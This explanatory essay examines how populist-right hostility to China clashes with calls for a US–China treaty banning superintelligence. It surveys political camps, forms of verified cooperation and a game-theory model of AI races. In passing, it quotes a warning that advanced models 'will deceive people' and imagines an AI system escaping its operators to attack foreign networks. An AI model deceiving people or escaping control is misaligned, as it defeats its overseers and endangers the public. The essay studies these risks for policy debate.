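# China hawkishness on the populist right and its conflict with international AI cooperation

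## The coalition against superintelligence and its disagreement over China

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies want to build it. Since October 2025, an American coalition has campaigned to stop them, arguing that nobody should build superintelligence now. The coalition includes AI safety advocates, who doubt that anyone could control such a system, as well as unions, churches and nationalists such as Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist who hosts the programme *War Room*.

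The coalition's members disagree about China. Many of the safety advocates think a limit on dangerous AI can hold only if Beijing accepts it too, so they see the Chinese government as a necessary partner. Bannon and much of the populist right treat the Chinese Communist Party as the enemy and want to cut it off from American technology. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that in Washington in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, and Bannon then asked from the same stage for a "quarantine" of the entire AI industry from the Party.

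Much of the argument is about race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers or states to cut back on safety because each fears that the other will get there first. A company that would like six more months of testing may release its model anyway if it expects a competitor to release in three, and governments can reason the same way about each other. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) warned that the two countries' contest could drive humanity "off a cliff". A government that worries about a race can try to slow its rival with export controls, which are legal limits on selling another country goods such as advanced AI chips, or access to them. It can also seek an agreement that slows both sides, but this requires verification, or ways for each party to check that the others are complying. Washington can impose export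 controls without Beijing's consent, which most kinds of verification would need.

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House announced the same month that the two leaders would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". American officials may therefore now use the term for any kind of AI, while the coalition uses it only for systems that outperform people.

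### The four camps

The safety advocates are researchers and campaigners who think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules on the companies developing the most advanced systems. They include the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind both of the coalition's founding documents. It was established in 2014, and Elon Musk and the investor Jaan Tallinn were early supporters. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, traces a deep split among safety advocates across several editions. The split is between those who want to shut down frontier development, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and people close to the AI company Anthropic, which some advocates regard as their best hope and others as a hypocrite.

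Their case for treating China as a partner rests largely on what Chinese scientists have said. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements, including a warning from Turing Award winner Andrew Yao that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng on the call for a prohibition under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. None of this commits the Chinese government to anything, but it shows that a Chinese scientist can make the argument in an official outlet, which has some significance in a country that censors its press.

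The populist right consists of nationalist conservatives hostile to large technology companies and established elites. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Bannon are its best-known voices on AI. Populists worry about losing control of AI, but for many of them this is probably not the main concern. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists the displacement of workers, the concentration of power in a tiny elite, and harm to children and local communities as concerns. Bannon calls all of this "technofeudalism". As Gage notes, "safety" in this camp usually refers to the safety of children, whereas a safety researcher would mean preventing extinction.

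The populists' standing with the administration is doubtful. Humans First, a group with Tea Party roots that campaigns against data centres and for an "America First AI policy", presents itself as the voice of Trump's base. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cites a source familiar with the administration who said that nobody in the group has any access to the White House.

The tech right has the access. It consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who favour fast AI development with little regulation. Its leading figures are David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The American Conservative describes it as the smallest and most influential group on the right. Its members believe that the United States is racing China for dominance this century and that any constraint could make it lose. Gage records that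 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes state regulation of AI.

The fourth camp consists of traditional national-security hawks in Congress, at think tanks such as the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, and among former officials. They see China as a hostile power and would rather pressure it than accommodate it. Most don't object to the American AI industry.

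Populists, the tech right and security hawks all call Beijing an adversary, but hostility to Beijing predicts very little about which AI policies someone on the American right supports. Chip sales are the clearest example. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, support selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, while the American Enterprise Institute and Hudson oppose it. When the administration loosened its controls in 2025, security experts and officials from Trump's first term wrote to the commerce secretary, calling the decision "a strategic misstep" (Phenomenal World, 2025). The populists side with the hawks. Hawley told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that beating China means constraining its use of American technology, and Bannon accused the "Broligarchs" of trying to hand the Chinese Communist Party the entire AI ecosystem.

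The alliances change over rules for American companies. Populists want constraints, the tech right wants almost none, and many hawks fear that heavy regulation would cost the country its lead. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, took a middle position when he spoke to Mitchell. He wanted enough transparency to hold technology elites to account, but with regulation limited so "that we don't lose to China". House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar line at a gathering of technology executives in March 2026, where, according to Fortune (2026), he asked them to keep chips and data centres out of adversaries' hands and to accept "some minor constraints" to that end. Some doubt how sincere the industry's hawkish talk is. A writer in UnHerd (2025) predicted that accelerationists, who favour rapid AI development, would come to sound like China hawks and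 "quietly continue business as usual".

The camps also overlap. Hawley belongs both to the national-security coalition, where Mitchell places him, and to the populist sceptics, where The American Conservative places him. Tim Estes, the founder of a company that makes the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that populists, social conservatives and security hawks together make up more than 80% of Trump's base and are at odds with the accelerationists. Estes offered no data for the figure and has an interest in the outcome.

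The alliance has already won in domestic fights. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after Sanders and Elizabeth Warren had opposed it alongside Bannon, Hawley and Rand Paul. They could defend a state's right to pass its own laws without agreeing on China. The alliance has done less well in elections. In the 2026 midterms a safety-minded network funded by Anthropic backed candidates of both parties. The Democrats it backed won, but most of the Republicans lost. Gage concludes that backing Republicans who share populist worries about large technology companies did not work this year.

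### The two documents

The coalition first became visible on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, denied that this was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the stronger word "prohibition" in its headline. Both descriptions are fair, because the prohibition has conditions for ending but nobody knows how to meet the scientific one.

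Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported more than 800 signatories on the day of release, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015 signatures. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed alongside Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. So did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Dastin (2025), in *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, read Bannon's support as a sign of growing unease among populists while people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts in the Trump administration. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also lists Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so Bannon and a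 senior figure in Chinese state academia have signed the same statement.

They could do so because the sentence omits the issues they would disagree about. Neither the statement nor the paragraph of context above it mentions China, a treaty or verification. The context paragraph refers to "national security risks" without naming a country, and the only builders of superintelligence it mentions are "leading AI companies". Neither text specifies who would impose the prohibition, so a populist can read it as an American law against American companies, while a safety advocate can read it as a goal for the whole world.

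The second document is much longer. In January 2026 the institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans for a secret meeting. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that none of them knew who else was coming. The Future of Life Institute has named some of the participants, including Joe Allen, technology editor of Bannon's *War Room*, and two staff members of the conservative Heritage Foundation. It also named the heads of MIRI and of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the international campaign for a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons.

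The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March, which sets out 33 principles under five headings. By December 2026, 908 people had signed it and 313 organisations had backed it. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio and Russell all signed again. New signatories included the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. The announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among the supporting organisations.

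Most of the principles concern what companies may do to people. They would make developers liable for defects, require tests of chatbots before release, deny AI systems legal personhood, and send some executives to prison for catastrophic harm. One principle, "No Superintelligence Race", repeats the demand of October 2025 but slightly weakens its condition. The Declaration requires consensus that development *can* be safe, rather than that it *will* be.

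Like the earlier statement, the Declaration does not mention China, treaties or verification between states. The race in its preamble is between companies to replace human beings. A clause that AI must be free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests" is its closest reference to Beijing. The closest it comes to verification is a call for independent oversight and review before development, with no provision for one state to check another. Fihn's presence in New Orleans makes the absence of a treaty more striking, although the published text does not explain it. Leaving these subjects out probably helped to get so many people to sign. It also means that nobody can fairly cite Bannon's signature as support for a deal with Xi, or Bengio's as support for cutting China off. Even on the points it covers, the Future of Life Institute's version commits signatories only to "the spirit" of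 the principles.

### Forms of cooperation and the trust each needs

"Cooperation with China" can mean anything from a conference to a ban, and a hawk may object to one and shrug at another.

The weakest form of international cooperation is a meeting of experts who speak only for themselves. In 2026, Yao, Bengio, Russell and other scientists signed a joint declaration on AI safety in London (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). Participants need to believe that their counterparts are giving honest opinions and that nobody is there to collect technical secrets. Governments need hardly any trust, since they have promised nothing.

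Official dialogue goes further, because officials speak for their states and can report back to people with power. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Each government has to believe that the other is not just stalling while its laboratories keep working. If that belief is wrong, the direct loss is small, though a hawk would add that talks can weaken the will to apply pressure.

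The September agreement between the US and China included an incident hotline, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. If an AI system escaped its operators in one country and attacked computer networks in the other, the victim would have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an assault. A call would help only if the caller was willing to admit an embarrassing failure and the listener was willing to believe it. Both sides have a selfish reason to use the hotline honestly, since neither gains from an accidental war.

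Under shared safety standards, cooperation would start to affect what developers do. The two countries might agree on which dangerous abilities to test for and on what a company must do when a model has them. China's counterpart for this work could be the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its leading figures include Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and State Council adviser Xue Lan. If each country runs its own tests, however, each must trust the other's results. Sharing the tests is also risky, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains some information about how to build one.

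Verified limits on computing power would require less trust. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can in principle count chips and measure power use, but they cannot measure ideas this way. An agreement might cap the chips at one site or the computation used to train a single model, and let each side check compliance through inspections, sales records or monitoring devices. Each government would still have to let inspectors from its rival or a neutral body near some of its most secret facilities, and trust that no large data centre had gone uncounted. A hawk who assumes that Beijing will cheat has no reason to accept a mere promise, but can consistently support a verified limit if the inspections are good enough.

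A treaty banning superintelligence would need all of this and more. The parties would have to agree on where ordinary AI ends and superintelligence begins before anyone had built a superintelligence. They would have to detect violations early enough to respond, since a state that secretly built a controllable superintelligence might gain an advantage that no later penalty could undo. Other countries with enough chips would have to join. The October 2025 statement makes scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in" conditions for lifting the ban, so the governments would also have to settle whose scientists count toward a consensus and how to measure buy-in in a one-party state.

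## What populist-right critics of AI want done about China

The Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026 to press Congress to act faster on AI. Several hundred people attended, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). They included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, clergy from several denominations, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026). Days earlier, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, and Trump had dismissed the industry's warnings as exaggerated.

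"When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," Sanders told the audience. He wanted Trump to use his summit with Xi the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He had asked for less in the spring. In the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which his Senate office released on 11 May, he wanted top scientists to share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous AI behaviour, and he wanted "progress towards a treaty" on superintelligence. By September he and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had also announced a bill with the same two aims as the treaty, so he was seeking American restraint and a deal with China at the same time. He also called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing", which probably made Trump less willing to negotiate the treaty.

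Bannon, who spoke next, wanted the government to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party that same day and turn to domestic regulation afterwards. Curi quotes him as demanding "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology". He did not expect Congress to pass a law slowing AI in time, and said, "This is going to have to be executive action."

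The other participants do not seem to have addressed the disagreement. Casar's remark that "we are closer than ever to breaking the dam on serious AI protections" was about momentum, not China. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Curi found that the speakers largely agreed the country needs stronger safeguards but agreed much less on what these should be. She records no reply to Bannon on China and no comment from him on the treaty.

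Populist-right critics of AI may soon have to decide whether to support the treaty Sanders wants. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, and neither party has held two thirds of the Senate since the 1960s. The treaty would therefore need Republican votes, and Republicans who already worry about superintelligence are the obvious candidates to provide them. A president can also make an agreement with a foreign leader without the Senate's approval, but the next president can usually drop it.

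Those Republicans' support for international cooperation on AI would depend more on what they think the United States should do about China than on how much they fear it. Some think America must build AI faster, and others think it must deny China the technology. A few would restrain AI at home whatever China does, or negotiate with China while the United States is ahead. Many hold more than one of these views.

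### Building faster

Populist critics of AI oppose the argument that the United States cannot restrict AI without losing to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN the weekend before the Assembly that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." He said emergency regulation by Congress would lose the race. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he also said "we can put guardrails".

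Grogan (2026), who ran the Domestic Policy Council in Trump's first term, gave a fuller version of this argument on the conservative site Townhall in May. He argued that data centres help American companies develop better chips, models and applications, so blocking that infrastructure would also block everything that depends on it. He said America's free-market system still outcompetes China's, but will do so only as long as America keeps building. He warned that if the country listens to Sanders and other critics, it will end up in a "truly dystopian future" dominated by AI under the Chinese Communist Party's control.

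Johnson's objection on CNN was that the United States would stop while China carried on. That objection does not apply to a limit that binds both countries and that inspectors can check. Johnson did not say that he would support such a limit, and he may have other reasons to oppose one.

Grogan is harder to persuade. If the American lead lasts only while construction continues, any cap on data centres looks like a defeat, even if China accepts it too. He might still accept a ban on superintelligence that left ordinary data centres alone. Trump's position depends largely on what he means by winning. If he thinks only one country can win at AI, and that the United States is about to do so, he has little reason to accept a deal in which neither side wins.

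### Denying China the technology

Bannon was campaigning against the Chinese Communist Party before he began campaigning against AI. In 2019 he helped found the Committee on the Present Danger: China, a group that opposed accommodation with Beijing. But when Salon reported on his AI campaign in June 2025, the remarks it quoted were about American AI leaders, and none concerned China. On *War Room* he had called the leaders of the AI industry "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", naming Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and "Dario", presumably Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He said they were "the most irresponsible people" and were after eternal life, money and power. "It must be stopped," he said.

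Fifteen months later Bannon put quarantining China ahead of regulating American companies. He may not have changed his mind, since he had held both views all along. But smuggling and spying don't stop on a given date, so a government that had to finish the quarantine first could put off regulation indefinitely. Bannon said "today", which suggests he has something quick in mind. Part of the quarantine could be quick, because the Commerce Department already has the legal power to restrict chip exports.

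Starting with China also makes tactical sense for Bannon. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) describes a January *War Room* broadcast in which journalist Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell told him that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI, and that three of them were united against the accelerationists. Security hawks mostly don't object to American AI companies, but they will still join a campaign against selling chips to Beijing.

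Bannon's specific demands at the Assembly all concerned technology reaching China by sale, smuggling or theft. Washington could meet all of them and still sign a treaty. But "every aspect of the ecosystem" could mean much more. If it covered contact between scientists, or the visits and technical exchanges that inspectors need, the two countries would have trouble designing a limit, let alone checking compliance. The word "quarantine" alone is not enough to conclude that Bannon supports or opposes a treaty.

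Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act on 29 January 2025, two days after the success of a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off Nvidia's market value. Decoupling means cutting ties with China in technology, investment, research and supply chains, and the bill would do this for AI. It would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. It would also bar American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and from investing in Chinese AI development.

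Under the bill, an individual could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and a company could face a $100 million fine. Critics pointed out that because the import ban covered software, an American might commit a serious crime by downloading DeepSeek's free model. Congress has not passed the bill.

The decoupling bill does not regulate how American companies build AI for Americans, but Hawley has pursued such rules separately. In September 2023 he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal published a framework that combined licences for developers of advanced AI with export controls against China. In September 2025 the two introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, and would fine those who refused at least $1 million a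 day. His plans for American companies grew more detailed over those two years, though his view of China hardly changed. Unlike Bannon at the Assembly, he has not insisted that the quarantine come before domestic rules.

Hawley's bills don't show how he would vote on a treaty. A senator can want total decoupling and also want Beijing to accept a limit on AI, just as a country can embargo a rival's arms industry while negotiating over its missiles. But the proposed ban on joint research could complicate a treaty, because unless Congress wrote an exemption, it could prevent American companies from working with Chinese ones on safety tests or on the tools each side would use to check the other.

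The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, shares the populists' alarm about Chinese theft but little of their hostility to the AI industry. Its director of AI policy, Yusuf Mahmood, co-wrote a paper in March 2026 called *The Data Center Water Use Hoax*, which Humans First supporters would dislike. On 16 April he testified before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) described the United States and China as "in a race to develop and deploy artificial intelligence" and said China was about seven months behind and cheating to keep up.

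Much of the testimony is about distillation, training one model on the answers of another. A Chinese developer opens fraudulent accounts with an American company, sends its model huge numbers of questions, and uses the replies as training data. The developer gets much of the benefit of expensive research without paying for it. Mahmood cites Anthropic's report that attackers generated more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, over 13 million of them by the Chinese company MiniMax. He also describes Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing more than two thousand pages of AI trade secrets.

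Mahmood goes beyond this evidence when he argues that distillation may explain why Chinese models stay a steady few months behind. He says independent innovation would be "highly unlikely" to produce such a regular gap. But Chinese companies also read published American research, hire people who trained in the United States and buy many of the same chips, and any of these could also explain a fairly constant gap. Mahmood concedes that nobody can easily estimate how much distillation speeds them up.

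If Johnson is right that China relies on distilling American models, an American pause would slow China too, at least for a while, because it would have less to copy. He would then have less reason to fear being overtaken, though he does not draw this conclusion.

Mahmood suggests a task force against distillation, legal protection for employees who report security flaws, and tests in which the National Security Agency acts as a Chinese attacker. He would have the Pentagon set minimum security standards for all large American AI developers, whether or not they sell to the military. He would also have Congress give $50 million to $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The center has received $30 million in total since 2023 and has 20 to 30 full-time staff.

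The testimony contains no proposal for a treaty or mutual limit, and no argument against one. The race it describes is a poor starting point for a joint limit, but several of its remedies would be useful under one. A ban on superintelligence would do little good if a spy could steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. An agency with no engineers could not check a Chinese declaration about computing power. Mahmood also wants an official intelligence estimate of China's progress in frontier AI, and negotiators would need something similar to decide what to ask for.

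Mahmood also reports that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American laboratories and research institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and he thinks the vast majority of them are probably Chinese nationals. He considers them a serious espionage risk because Chinese law requires citizens to help with intelligence work, but he does not recommend removing them. A quarantine that covered people would take many researchers out of American laboratories, which campaigners against superintelligence might welcome but campaigners for American dominance could not.

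### Restraining AI at home whatever China does

Other populists object to AI for reasons that have little to do with China. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, is the best example. In spring 2025 she voted for Trump's budget bill, which at the time contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. She then came out against the moratorium, saying she had not known it was in the bill. "This moratorium is not what President Trump ran on," she told Salon in June, calling it "a poison pill". She changed her position over states' rights and did not mention China in her remarks to Salon.

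A month later, after Trump signed executive orders to speed up AI and the building of data centres, Greene wrote on X that "Competing with China does not mean become like China". She was worried about states losing their powers, machines replacing workers on a huge scale, and data centres using up water. Johnson sees China's system as the reason to hurry, but Greene thinks that hurrying could give Americans some of what they dislike about that system.

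National conservatives made a similar case at their annual conference in Washington in September 2025. Hawley said the AI revolution was working against the liberty and worth of ordinary working people and enriching a powerful elite. He traced it to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argued that artificial superintelligence would ruin everything national conservatives care about. The conference also hosted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, so its speakers did not all agree on AI. If Hawley and Miller are right, AI would harm Americans whether it was built in California or Hangzhou.

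Hawley wants to keep AI from China for military and economic reasons, and to restrain it at home for moral reasons and because of its effects on workers. The two positions are only loosely connected, since he could give up either set of reasons and still hold the other.

Joe Allen of *War Room*, who has written a book on transhumanism, described the mood of this camp to Salon. He put Alex Jones, the founder of the conspiracy site Infowars, at one end for taking the idea of runaway AI "entirely too seriously", and "normie-con" conservatives who don't know or don't care about the technology at the other. Between them he saw large numbers of traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims with "enormous apprehension". Allen thought Bannon meant his talk of blasphemy more literally than Allen himself would. Polling by the Pew Research Center partly supports Allen's account. It found that 56% of Republicans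 worried that regulation of AI would not go far enough, compared with 64% of Democrats.

None of this shows what Allen wants from Beijing. Glenn Beck's signatures on the superintelligence statement and the Pro-Human Declaration don't show what he wants either, because neither document mentions China. He could have signed both while believing that America should stop alone, that it should stop only together with China, or that it should cut China off first.

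Someone who would stop AI development at home regardless of China does not need a treaty, but has no reason to reject one either. This position is probably the easiest to combine with what the safety advocates want, since it does not require China to move first. They would still find it incomplete, because if the danger is that a superintelligent system escapes control, an American ban protects Americans only until somebody builds one elsewhere. An American law could, however, address much of Greene's worries about jobs, states' rights and water whatever China did. A populist with those worries can get what they want without thinking about verification, and may see little point in pushing for it.

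### Negotiating from strength

Some writers for conservative outlets do consider an agreement with China. Robert Maginnis is a retired army officer and the senior fellow for national security at the Family Research Council, an evangelical lobbying group. His article *Trump and Xi Are Meeting about AI* (2026) appeared in the council's publication, The Washington Stand, two days before Trump's summit with Xi in May 2026. Most of it is hawkish. Maginnis calls AI the decisive strategic terrain of the century and describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses it to track Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang. He thinks this reflects a view of people as "data to be monitored, predicted, and managed", the opposite of the biblical view.

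Yet he supports talks between the two governments, which were expected to explore formal channels of communication on AI risks. "That conversation is necessary," he wrote. He wants the United States to lead it, which he thinks takes moral clarity as well as technological strength. Two of his other views give him some reason to want talks as well as restrictions. Drawing on an analysis in National Review, he suggests that export controls may have backfired by pushing China to build its own chips and software, so he has less faith than Bannon or Hawley that America can keep the technology to itself. He also warns that centralised manipulation through AI is a risk "regardless of which country controls" the systems.

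Maginnis does not go as far as Sanders. He endorses a conversation about risk but does not say whether he supports a treaty or a ban on superintelligence. His piece is a signed commentary, so it does not establish that the Family Research Council has taken a position on the talks.

The boldest proposal came from Patrick Dugan, an independent AI researcher, in *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here’s How*. It was published by the Daily Caller News Foundation, which supplies articles to conservative news sites, with its usual note that the views were the author's own. Dugan does not describe himself as a conservative, but he was plainly writing for conservatives. He compares the AI race to the domino theory, the belief that if Vietnam fell to communism its neighbours would follow, which led Americans into a war with an enemy they had misunderstood. He argues that the equivalent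 mistake today is to assume that superintelligence is easy to control and that China wants it.

In Dugan's account, the Chinese Communist Party has kept Lenin's approach to power and dropped Marx's theory of history. It values power because power brings stability, and it envisions a future of human beings under its direction, with no place for a machine that nobody can direct. He writes that Chinese leaders do "not desire superintelligence" but "fear they need it to compete". He thinks Beijing would regulate superintelligence research by default if it did not fear American supremacy.

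He therefore wants Trump to offer Xi a deal, which he calls the "Big Beautiful Treaty", while the United States is ahead. It would cover exports from Taiwan and the wider balance of power, set up a jointly funded task force against rogue AI and cyberterrorism, and include a safety pledge on robots and on AI research that improves itself. The two countries would remain rivals but limit the worst dangers.

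Dugan infers all of this from the Party's ideology and general posture, and he cites no Chinese document or official. The same ideology could also support the opposite conclusion, since a party that wants power above all might want superintelligence very much if its scientists said they could control it. Reluctance also doesn't prevent a race, because Beijing might build superintelligence only out of fear that Washington will build it first. From the outside, a frightened competitor looks much like an eager one. The difference would appear only if someone proposed a limit, which a frightened government might accept but a government that wanted superintelligence for itself would reject.

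Mahmood reads Beijing differently, citing an American intelligence assessment that the Party hopes to achieve world dominance in AI by 2030. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a country can aim to lead the world in robots, factory software and military AI without wanting a machine cleverer than its own leaders. The plan China published in 2017 set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which does not require superintelligence. Evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to ban superintelligence.

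Mahmood also cites an estimate that all the Chinese owners of AI computing power combined have about a fifth as much as Google alone. He uses the figure for another purpose, but it is the best one for anyone who wants to bargain from strength. Such a lead would give a negotiator leverage, though it might not last if Maginnis is right about Chinese chips.

Even a strong negotiator would face the objection that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised in spring 2026, when Sanders brought Chinese experts into a discussion at the Capitol. Bessent complained that Sanders had brought in foreigners to advise on American AI rules, according to Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the pro-restraint Quincy Institute. He thought the danger was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". That objection would rule out a treaty that the two countries wrote as equals, but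 not one in which China accepted limits that Washington had drafted. Beijing would presumably want something in return for accepting them.

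## How hostility toward a rival changes the risks taken in a race

Johnson wants to outbuild China and Bannon wants to cut it off, and each expects his policy to make Americans safer. Many safety advocates fear that treating China as an enemy will instead lead both countries to build dangerous systems sooner and with less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a short mathematical model to examine how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. The model helps show when each of these views would be right.

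### The model

Each team has a randomly assigned capability, meaning its skill at building AI, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

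A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins safely, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues point out that AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If both teams choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. To find where they settle, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

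The cut adds ε to the probability that the team's AI fails in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, so the team loses ε/2 on average.

The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, the probability that the two scores were close enough for the cut to change the result. Each extra win replaces a rival's victory, worth s(1 − e) on average, with the team's own, worth s. The difference is se, so the benefit is εse/μ.

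Teams keep cutting while the benefit exceeds the cost, and stop when se/μ = 1/2. This gives

s = μ/(2e)

with a ceiling of 1, which applies whenever μ is at least 2e. The paper's formula for any number of teams, n, is s = μ/(en), which gives the same answer for two.

The table gives the results for a few values. Its last column comes from another version of the model, in which every team knows every team's capability.

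| Spread of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Safety level, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |

When nobody knows the competitors' capabilities, safety depends only on the ratio of the spread of capability (μ) to enmity (e). Doubling enmity halves safety, doubling the spread instead removes the danger altogether, and doubling both changes nothing.

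In the version with known capabilities, the danger depends instead on how much the team that is behind dreads losing. Suppose the leader has an advantage of Δ and chooses a safety level of s. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its safety to just under s − Δ, which would then be its payoff from winning. If it gives up, it gets s(1 − e), where e is its enmity toward the leader. It therefore gives up as long as se is no greater than Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e. A leader with an advantage of 0.25 can choose 0.5 if the rival's enmity is 0.5, but only 0.25 if the rival's enmity is 1. For an American leader, that means China's enmity matters more than America's.

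Average risk is higher in every row of the table when teams know each other's capabilities, because teams that can see a race is close will gamble. This is awkward for supporters of verification, because inspectors who count chips also reveal who is ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can obstruct the trust an agreement needs, and a working agreement would remove the reason to gamble.

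### What hostility and chip controls do in the model

Calling the Chinese Communist Party a mortal enemy makes a Chinese victory sound worse. If the people who run a laboratory or a government come to believe this, their enmity (e) rises and their safety level falls.

A rise in one team's hostility can make both teams take more risks. The paper gives every team the same enmity, though a footnote mentions unequal enmity as a possible refinement. If μ stays at 0.5 and only one team's e rises from 0.5 to 1, the same method gives that team a safety level of about 0.34 and its rival about 0.39, down from 0.5 for both. The rival's enmity has not changed, but it takes fewer precautions because it now faces a more reckless opponent. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 64%.

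A hawk can accept all of this and still defend chip controls. When capabilities vary widely, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins, so there is little reason to do it. If denying China chips widens the differences in capability, it has the same effect as a rise in μ. The hawk can admit that the controls raise enmity and need only argue that they widen the gap by a larger factor.

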